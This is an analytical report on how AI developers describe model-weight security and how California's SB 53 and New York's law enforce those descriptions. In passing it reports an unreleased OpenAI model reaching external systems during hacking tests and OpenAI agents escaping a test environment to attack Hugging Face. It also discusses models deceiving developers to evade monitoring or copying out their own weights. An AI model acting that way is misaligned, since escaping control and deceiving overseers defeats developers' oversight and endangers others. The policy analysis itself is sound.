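The resemblance between OpenAI's document and xAI's June version is much closer. Two consecutive sentences about how the company weighs the risk that remains after its safeguards, more than 50 words in all, are identical. In one, each company says it reviews "the risk tiers" for each type of risk. OpenAI defines these tiers over several pages, but xAI's document doesn't contain any. xAI may have copied from OpenAI, whose text came out a month earlier, or both may have used the same source. In their security passages, both companies also describe their standards as "supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations" and their access as "tightly managed".

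The phrase "tightly managed" has no fixed meaning, so two companies that both use it may manage access very differently. Standard wording can be useful when its terms have fixed meanings, as many do in insurance contracts, because readers can then compare companies by looking for the few places where the texts differ.

### What a list of controls is good for

Publishing a list still has advantages over publishing nothing, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework. Some of OpenAI's statements commit it to a good deal. For example, OpenAI writes that it protects model weights through encryption, without limiting this to a site or a type of model, so a single unencrypted copy on a forgotten server would arguably contradict that statement. Not specifying sites makes the list less informative, but it may also make this commitment broader. Other statements, such as that OpenAI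 "may" log how staff are given access, commit it to very little.

Lists also let readers follow changes. Anyone who compares xAI's two versions can see that it removed the claim about non-state actors. Meta's change log records that in April 2026 the company replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as its response to a critical model. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

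Omissions can also be informative to a reader who knows what to look for. A journalist or a large customer could use RAND's benchmarks to ask OpenAI whether it tracks every copy of the weights, where it keeps the encryption keys and how many people can make a full copy. OpenAI could reply that its list is non-exhaustive, but specific questions would be harder to dismiss than a general request for reassurance.

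Developers may give more detail in the reports they publish with individual models. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a system card, the technical document many developers publish at launch, can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. Meta promises an overview of its weight security in each of its "preparedness reports", and announced such a report for its model Muse Spark in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

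### OpenAI's other security rules

OpenAI's legal filing doesn't include all of its security practices. OpenAI calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI reasonably explains that it keeps the voluntary document separate because that document is also meant to advance the science of managing such risks and needs room to evolve. But having two documents also allows a company to keep its more ambitious promises out of the text it files under SB 53.

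In August 2026, less than three months after publishing the filing, OpenAI tightened its controls on sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. It did so after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal hacking tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of a certain kind and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it considered outdated for models that can hack on their own.

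The filing already listed sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. The incident doesn't show that this was false, since restrictions that apply "by default" can have exceptions, and a model can reach an outside system without transferring its weights. But the same description would be true before and after OpenAI tightened its controls, so a reader relying on the filing wouldn't learn that they had changed.

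OpenAI was more specific when it announced the changes than in its filing. It said that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work, and that it would halt a suspicious process unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Both figures concern the behaviour of models rather than the theft of weights, but they show that a developer can publish numbers about its security.

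Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk. In its filing, OpenAI defines three tiers of hacking ability but gives a single list of security controls, and it doesn't say which become stricter when a model reaches a higher tier.

### How outsiders estimate the level

People who estimate developers' security levels appear to rely more on their contacts than on published documents. In *Security*, task force co-lead Lisa Thiergart put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3 but didn't explain how she reached that estimate. Later in the talk, she based some informal figures about developers' staff on her own dealings with the companies, so her estimate of their security levels may well have the same basis. She also thought that some developers, which she didn't name, were at "a much lower security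 point".

Her work gives her a better view than most outsiders have, and companies may tell her things they wouldn't publish. But nobody else can check the estimate, and it dates from May 2025, before SB 53 became law.

OpenAI's filing does little to confirm or correct such estimates. A company at SL2 and a company at SL3 could both truthfully publish the same text, so it is evidence for SL3 only if the company at SL3 would be more likely to publish it. A company with stronger security might be somewhat more willing to mention rate limits or approval by several people, but its lawyers' caution probably affects the wording at least as much.

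Thiergart also said that in May 2025 some developers' weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. This is easier to compare with RAND's levels than a list of controls is, because RAND rules it out from SL2 upwards. A developer that allowed it had therefore not met even SL2. A developer could rule it out with one sentence in its framework, and that sentence would hardly help an attacker, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI have not done so.

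## What more is learned when a developer names the attackers it defends against?

In May 2025, Anthropic published a list of the attackers that its security should keep away from its model weights, and a list of those it did not claim to stop. OpenAI, Meta and xAI have never stated which attackers might get past their defences.

Both lists belong to the ASL-3 Security Standard, part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This voluntary policy required stronger protection for more dangerous models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed level 3 once it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it was applying level 3 to its new Claude Opus 4, as Crouse reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The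 company had not established that the model needed level 3 and described the step as a precaution.

### Which attackers the standard covers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the standard, which requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The table compares the attackers Anthropic names with RAND's classes. The matches are approximate because Anthropic describes who the attackers are, while RAND specifies the people, money and time they have.

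| Attacker | In scope? | Nearest RAND class | Why the match is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists and criminal hacker groups | Yes | OC1 to OC3 | Their skill and persistence vary |
| Organised cybercrime groups and terrorist organisations | Yes | OC3 | Some could spend more than $1 million |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | OC3 | A large technology company could far exceed OC3 |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Yes | Weaker than OC3's insider | RAND's insider starts with significant access |
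| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | OC3 | Their access varies |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | OC2 or OC3 | A state may put large resources behind an untargeted campaign |
| State programmes that target Anthropic | No | OC4 and OC5 | A small targeted operation might be only OC3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | OC4 | Anthropic gives no names or budgets |

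The ASL-3 standard therefore covers roughly the outside attackers in OC3. A developer at RAND's SL3 should also be able to stop an employee who already has significant access, so ASL-3 requires less than SL3 despite the similar name.

Anthropic calls the excluded employees "sophisticated insiders", which is misleading because its definition depends on access rather than skill. A researcher who can request temporary access to a system that processes the weights counts as sophisticated, even if he would not know how to hide a theft. The 50 employees who can read the weights in Nevo's example are insiders of this kind.

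Among outsiders, the standard excludes about ten non-state groups, but the report's summary excludes all "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", a common security term for patient and capable attackers, of whom there may well be more than ten.

Anthropic left out national governments and the strongest non-state groups because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is reasonable if the thief is also the user, since a government with its own weapons laboratories has little to learn from Claude Opus 4. But a thief can sell or publish the weights, and the eventual user could then be one of the amateurs the standard is concerned with. The reasoning also does not cover the theft in *AI 2027*, where China steals a model to speed up its AI research.

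### What changed eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that the standard was active, Anthropic added the exclusion of employees with access. The same update also excluded employees working for a foreign state.

A reader of the policy's main text could easily have missed the change. Anthropic's 14 May policy kept the earlier sentence promising to evaluate whether the company was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". The new limits were in a footnote to the words "internal employees".

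One participant in a later online discussion doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees from the attackers it defends against and still be highly protected from organised crime. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a defence that cannot stop the employee may not stop the criminals either. This is a good objection, but a company can make a stolen account less useful even if it cannot stop a determined employee. For example, the account's owner may notice requests he never made.

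### What the activation report adds about controls

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and described four in some detail. The first restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Under the second, an employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The third blocks unapproved software on staff devices, and the fourth requires extra review of changes to sensitive code.

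This is more informative than OpenAI's later filing, in which OpenAI mentions approval by several people but doesn't specify which actions need it. Anthropic also disclosed that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". RAND asks for at least 5 percent at SL3, so Anthropic met that figure if RAND would count the adjacent roles.

The report also describes unfinished work. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult, so they were presumably not that low yet. It gave no figure for the limits, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation of how long it would take to copy the weights out. Anthropic also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some existed when it activated the standard.

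Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic required partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access. That requirement matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their cloud customers.

### Could a cloud company steal Claude?

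In November 2025, Habryka argued on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. His argument had four steps:

1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Customers can use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so copies of the weights are probably in a large number of their data centres.
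3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds the weights. It could alter the access records, for instance, or secretly direct a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.
4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights from the machine's memory. Anthropic had itself co-written a paper on what a data centre would need to prevent this, and Habryka inferred that most data centres did not yet have it.

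Habryka's concern was whether the policy meant anything. He did not think such a theft was likely, and he did not consider Anthropic's arrangements especially reckless. He gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

One critic replied that a theft would be a serious crime and that no executive would risk the company for it. Habryka answered that companies have committed serious frauds before, citing Volkswagen's emissions scandal. More importantly, Anthropic's standard lists attackers by type and doesn't exclude those who are unlikely to try. RAND's classes also depend on attackers' capabilities rather than their motives. If a low probability of attack counted as protection, a developer could claim to be protected against almost any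 group with no obvious reason to steal from it.

### Anthropic's reply

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. When Habryka asked whether this meant that a cloud company could not extract the weights even with an executive's support, Clinton pointed him to the 14 May update.

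Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, made the same point in more detail. He thought people at a cloud company who have authorised access to the weights count as insiders, so the update had put them out of scope. He cited a definition from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he read as covering people outside a company's staff. His main concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups, whom simpler security could stop.

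Clinton's two answers are compatible because Anthropic can require the same controls in every data centre without claiming that those controls would stop the people who run the data centres.

The policy's wording nevertheless seems to favour Habryka. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and an Amazon technician is not an internal employee of Anthropic. The standard also deals with partners' data centres under a separate heading. Habryka had informally asked between five and 15 people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He put the chance that a neutral judge would agree with him at about 75 percent, but Karnofsky remained unconvinced.

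The number of people excluded depends heavily on how "sophisticated insider" is defined. Habryka had assumed from the text that there were 50 to 100 such insiders, but he estimated 2,000 to 3,000 under what he took to be Karnofsky's definition. By Nevo's method, if each person has a hypothetical 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that nobody leaks them is about 90 percent for 100 people but only about 8 percent for 2,500. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access and thought that most of the excluded people worked at Anthropic.

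The footnote refers to "access to systems that process model weights", which is broader than authorised access to the weights themselves. For example, a technician may be able to walk up to a server without having permission to read anything on it. Karnofsky said he had meant authorised access and wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

By his definition, the technician is not a sophisticated insider, so a corporate espionage team that relied on the technician might be in scope again, and Anthropic would then need to be highly protected against it. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he was not personally confident.

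### What the dispute could not settle

The participants also disagreed about whether this was technically possible. One commenter described Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its employees could read customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have often found ways around its protections. He thought a mildly sophisticated team could read the weights from a typical machine while it was running Claude.

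Both arguments are plausible. The commenter's evidence concerns one company's design, while Habryka drew a general lesson from past attacks and did not demonstrate one on Anthropic's machines. Outsiders could not have settled the question without details that Anthropic would not discuss, such as which hardware runs Claude, who can enter the buildings, and whether anyone has tested the machines against an attacker with physical access. If Habryka was right about the hardware, Anthropic's list of attackers seemed to require confidential computing, which shields data inside the chip. RAND places that defence at SL4, although the list resembles SL3.

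By contrast, a single sentence could have settled who counts as an insider. Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an exception for large cloud companies, choose a different word for the excluded group, or at least define "insider". Any of these would have told readers more without helping a thief. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification in the next version of the policy, and that the episode had made him more doubtful that including so much detail was a good idea.

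### Anthropic's SB 53 filing

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls it the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic says it complies with SB 53 through this framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

In its announcement, Anthropic summarizes the framework's main subjects, which include cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control over them. On weight security, the summary contains only the phrase "how we protect model weights". It mentions no attackers or security level, and does not indicate whether the filing repeats the lists from the voluntary policy.

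SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it files, so a list of attackers in the filing would be a legal commitment. Anthropic can change a list that appears only in its voluntary policy whenever it likes. Anthropic argued in the same announcement that SB 53 makes it harder for companies to quietly abandon their safety commitments, but the law can do this only for commitments in the filing.

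When the framework first appeared, the web portal that hosts it also made the text hard to download or copy. Anyone who wanted to compare it with the policy line by line had to get around this first.

### From security standards to roadmaps and risk reports

Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has a section of recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own goals, and a section on "Risk Reports". An appendix of notes now covers the AI Safety Levels.

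Anthropic's explanation for the change concerns state attackers. It thought one company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND's view that robust protection against states is not yet possible without help from the national security community. RAND said this about SL5 but not about SL4, the other level meant for state attackers, so the argument gives less reason not to promise SL4.

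The new structure helps readers in one way, because a roadmap can describe plans to improve security, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish. According to Zvi's detailed critique of the new version, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. But it contains goals instead of firm commitments, and Zvi asks why Anthropic did not put the measures in the policy itself. He reports that Karnofsky thinks the new version effectively preserves the policy's goals, but he disagrees. He thinks Anthropic now promises little more than to make a good argument for releasing a model, and that Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is good.

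In April 2026, Anthropic publicly updated the roadmap. It announced that it had launched its planned "moonshot R&D projects" and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for them. Outsiders can see from this update that the company is doing the work it said it would do, but not which attackers it can now stop.

The risk reports could help more, because the policy provides for outside reviewers. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. A reviewer with enough access could answer a question like Habryka's without publishing the layout of a data centre. How much the public would learn depends on what the report covers and how much Anthropic redacts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July,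 keeps separate sections on redactions and on the reviewers' access.

### The levels that Google recommends

Google refers to RAND's levels directly. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, added recommended security levels to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, recommends a level for each of five dangerous capabilities:

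| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | These actors are unlikely to be able to mount an OC3 theft |
| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt, and stronger security would slow innovation |
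| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | SL2+ | The harm develops slowly and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities |

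Google uses RAND's levels for their goals and principles, and states that it does not use their lists of measures. This is consistent with RAND's warning against treating those lists as a standard, but it also means Google does not commit to any particular measure on them.

Google devised "SL2+", which extends RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". These include background checks for staff with sensitive access, an insider-risk team, and simulated attacks that imitate very capable hackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of GovAI, a research organisation, explains that earlier versions of the framework recommended plain SL2 for misuse. The reviewer welcomes the change because insiders are increasingly recognised as a threat.

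Readers could easily misunderstand SL2+, however. It addresses attackers much like those in OC3, whom a system at RAND's SL3 should probably stop, but Google claims only that the additional measures "address risks" from them. Naming an attacker therefore doesn't establish how well a developer can resist it.

Google's reasoning is more useful than the labels because it shows which risks the company has decided to accept. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model with strong hacking skills, but still recommends a security level that isn't meant to stop them. An outsider can dispute that choice, for instance by arguing that defenders would need months to adapt while a state could use the stolen model at once.

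Google's framework would probably recommend SL3 for Agent-2, the model China steals in *AI 2027*, because Agent-2 speeds up research but doesn't yet replace whole teams. OpenBrain has already reached SL3 when the theft happens. If Dean is right about what states can do, Google's recommendation would be too low for such a model. Google defends SL3 by arguing that the acceleration would come from models built into how a company works, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief.

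### A recommended level is not a level reached

Google doesn't state in its security sections which level it has reached. It writes that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels but doesn't specify where or by how much. Google has people attack its security infrastructure to test it, but the framework includes no results.

The recommended level is also not a firm requirement. Google may accept a model's risk if the security matches the recommendation or if the company otherwise considers it adequate, for example because it is at least as strong as the security of other models with similar capabilities. If a rival protected an equally dangerous model at SL2, Google could apparently protect its own model at SL2 even though it recommends SL3.

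Google argues that strong security achieves little unless the whole industry adopts it. This is partly right, because a thief who cannot steal Google's model may steal an equally capable one from another developer. But protecting any one model still leaves the thief fewer targets, and no other developer has an equivalent of the most capable model. If all developers judged their security against one another's, each could wait for somebody else to improve first.

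Google appears to have no separate filing for SB 53. The GovAI review contrasts it with Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published compliance frameworks, and tentatively approves of Google's decision not to. The public can therefore find the attackers Google names, the security levels it recommends and its reasons in the same document it uses to comply with the law. That document covers the main elements of the Californian clause, because it discusses both exfiltration and unauthorised modification, and both insiders and outsiders. It also mentions "unreleased model parameters" but doesn't define "unreleased".

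A single document does not make the commitments stronger, though. Google recommends levels and reserves the right to accept others, so it would be hard to show that the company had failed to follow its own framework on the basis of security below SL3 alone.

### What a named attacker still leaves out

The questions used earlier for OpenAI, Meta and xAI show how far Anthropic's and Google's texts go:

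| | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Google's framework, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which asset? | Weights of models under ASL-3 | Weights of models with a listed capability |
| Which attacker? | Lists of attackers in and out of scope | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers at SL2+; RAND's classes at SL3 and SL4 |
| What chance, and for how long? | "Highly protected"; no number or duration | No number or duration |
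| Which sites? | All deployment environments, according to Clinton | Not given |
| In place or planned? | In place, with some controls preliminary | Recommended; no level given as reached |
| Who checked? | Anthropic; outside auditors reviewed an early design | Google; no results given |

When a developer names the attackers it defends against, outsiders can find mistakes and disagreements without inside information. Habryka based his case on a published policy, the regions where customers can use Claude, and general knowledge about hardware. He could not have made the same case against OpenAI's filing, because it lists controls, which does not imply that a cloud company's espionage team would fail to steal the weights.

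Knowing which attackers a developer excludes is as useful as knowing which it includes. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies use an insider's administrator credentials. In May 2025, Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against either a state that targeted it or an employee with that kind of access. A reader worried about this scenario could learn from Anthropic's own text that the standard did not cover it. In OpenAI's table, the same reader would find controls against insiders but no indication of their limits.

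But knowing which attackers a developer defends against doesn't show how likely it is to stop them. A developer that stops 60 percent of criminal gangs and one that stops 99 percent could both consider themselves highly protected, and neither Anthropic nor Google has published test results that would distinguish between the two cases. Neither has published how many people have access to the weights, although Habryka and Karnofsky's disagreement shows how important that number is.

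Anthropic's specific lists also exposed it to a public accusation that it had broken its own policy, and one of the people responsible for that policy concluded that the policy was probably too detailed. SB 53 lets a developer avoid such accusations by naming no attackers.

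## What follows under these laws if the description is false or the weights are stolen?

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but having its weights stolen is not a violation. The fines apply to a developer that fails to publish an adequate framework, ignores its framework, makes false statements or fails to report certain incidents.

### Three ways to break the law

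Under California's law, a developer can be liable in three ways for what it writes about weight security. One is failing to publish a compliant framework, for instance by leaving out weight security altogether. A vague passage is harder to penalise because the clause requires only a description.

A developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. If it has promised that two managers will approve every new account with access to the weights, opening a single account with only one manager's approval is a violation, even if nobody misuses the account.

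SB 53 bars a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with its framework. The ban could cover statements made outside the framework, such as in a blog post or an interview. A related ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it also applies to frontier developers with less revenue, but the law sets fines only for large ones.

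Both bans have an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If a security chief says that every copy of the weights is encrypted, and sincerely believes it but has never checked, the statement was made in good faith but perhaps wasn't reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could still be fined for not following it. The fine depends on how severe the violation is.

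Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. Neither California nor New York lets private parties sue under its law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. A customer or campaign group that finds a false statement therefore has to persuade the attorney general to act.

A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's yearly revenue, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue count as large. The total could be much higher if a court finds many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. If a developer gave 30 people access with one approval instead of the promised two, a court might count one violation, for a maximum fine of $1 million, or 30, for a maximum of $30 million.

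### Why a specific claim is easier to prove false

Consider two sentences that a developer might publish:

- "We protect our unreleased weights with layered, regularly reviewed security controls."
- "A criminal group with ten experienced hackers, $1 million and six months could not copy our unreleased weights."

Suppose a gang of that size steals the weights with an exposed password. The general sentence would still be true if the developer had several controls and reviewed them on a schedule. The attorney general could call it misleading, but would have to show that it gave readers a false impression. The theft would prove that the sentence about the criminal group was false. If the developer had hired ten testers on those terms and they had reached the weights in a month, their report would be enough to prove it false even without a theft.

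The developer could still rely on the good-faith exception. Its claim was probably reasonable if a capable outside team had recently spent six months trying to steal the weights and failed. The exception would be much harder to use if the developer had never run such a test, or knew that the testers had succeeded.

A careful developer would write that such a group "would probably fail". One theft doesn't disprove this, because a defence that stops 95 percent of such attacks still lets one in 20 through. To disprove the statement, the attorney general would need evidence about the odds, such as the results of several tests. A theft by a foreign intelligence service wouldn't disprove either version, since both concern only criminals.

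SB 53 therefore penalises false specific claims but does not reward true ones, which may be one reason xAI dropped its claim about non-state actors.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The only public test of SB 53 so far depended on the wording of a developer's own promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

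The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level the framework required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's indirect tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model, though the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

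Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought SB 53 required very little, since a company may choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome seems to be public.

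A similar complaint about weight security would be harder to make. The Midas Project could work from public facts because OpenAI had published its framework, the model's rating and a safety report. If one employee copied the weights without a second person's approval, no public document would show it. Even if someone leaked that fact, OpenAI could reply that its current filing doesn't require a second approval for that action.

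The complaint also relied on the Preparedness Framework, which is now separate from OpenAI's SB 53 filing. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore no longer be enforceable in the same way, though the ban on misleading statements could still apply to it.

### If a state steals the weights and nobody gets hurt

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model, as China does in *AI 2027*, and the developer finds out a week later. Nobody has been hurt. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. On the most natural reading of section 22757.11(d), this theft doesn't qualify under any of the four definitions:

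| Type of critical safety incident | Does the theft qualify? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is hurt | Somebody is later hurt as a result |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Probably not, because people carried out the theft | The thief causes a catastrophe with the model |
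| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is hurt | Somebody is later hurt as a result |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test for this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, because the model did nothing | The model secretly helps the thief |

The answer is least obvious for catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses this term for a material, foreseeable risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must play a material part in the disaster. Poor protection of the weights could well fall under "storage".

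The theft could conceivably cause a loss of that size, because SB 53 counts intangible property and secret weights are worth less once a rival has them. But the developer still has its own copy, and the act excludes any fall in the value of the developer's shares.

The larger obstacle is that the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Theft is among those crimes, but only when the model commits it, so it does not cover spies copying a model's weights.

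A model stolen by spies has not evaded anyone, and the thieves now control the copy. A lawyer could still argue that it has evaded its developer's control, especially since SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation. That argument would be much stronger if the model had copied out its own weights. It would also be stronger if the spies had left the break-in to AI agents running on a frontier model without meaningful human oversight, because that model would then be carrying out a cyberattack. The damage would still have to exceed the threshold.

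Theft of model weights can create a catastrophic risk, since the thief might later use the model to build a weapon. The ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk therefore probably covers statements about weight security. But the duty to report begins only when harm has occurred, and by then the developer may not know that the stolen copy was involved.

This is an interpretation of the statute. No court appears to have ruled on the point, and no lawyer seems to have published a contrary reading. A contrary reading could apply the words "results in death or bodily injury" only to exfiltration, so that any unauthorised access would be reportable. That seems strained, because access, modification and exfiltration all share the object "the model weights", and the condition comes after it.

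SB 53's whistleblower provisions in California's Labor Code support the narrower reading. They define a critical safety incident to include access to, or modification or exfiltration of, weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum amount. The legislature evidently knew how to cover a theft that causes only financial loss, but did not do so in the definition that triggers reports.

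The wider definition helps determine who gets whistleblower protection, which covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. Staff who guard the weights would very likely qualify. They can report their employer to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe it has violated SB 53. Such reports may be the state's best chance of learning that a description of weight security is false.

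The theft could also expose a violation. If spies used an account that only one manager had approved, and the developer had promised in its framework to require two approvals, the attorney general could seek a fine for the broken promise. But SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to tell the state about the theft unless the developer had promised in its framework to do so, though other laws might.

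Even a theft that injured someone might not become public, because California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

### What New York changed

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines critical safety incidents and catastrophic risks the same way California does, so a theft that injures nobody would probably go unreported in New York too.

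When an incident qualifies, a developer has 72 hours to report it in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72 hours can start before the developer is certain, once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

New York has the same false-statement rule and good-faith exception as California. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a court counted each of the 30 improperly approved accounts in the example as a separate violation, the maximum would be $88 million.

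Unlike SB 53, the New York act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState reports that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, thought the state's labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

New York's original 2025 bill would have gone further on theft. Its "safety incidents" included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). A foreign state's theft of a dangerous model would probably have met that test even if no one had been hurt. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* mentioned breaches by outside attackers as possible reportable incidents.

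The original bill also set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million and would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState. Legislators later dropped these provisions. The new state office can consider additional requirements, so it might restore some of the reporting.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that California had fined anyone under SB 53. The state had sued OpenAI, but apparently on other grounds.

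California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

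The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The case concerns agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment, not theft. But two of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it described its monitoring and its secure test environments, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies.

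The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 might support a case under it. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal one maximum fine under SB 53.

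But the state also wants the court to restrict OpenAI's conduct and make the company surrender any profits from it. SB 53's penalty section provides neither remedy. SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so a developer that misdescribed its weight security might face claims under both SB 53 and those laws.

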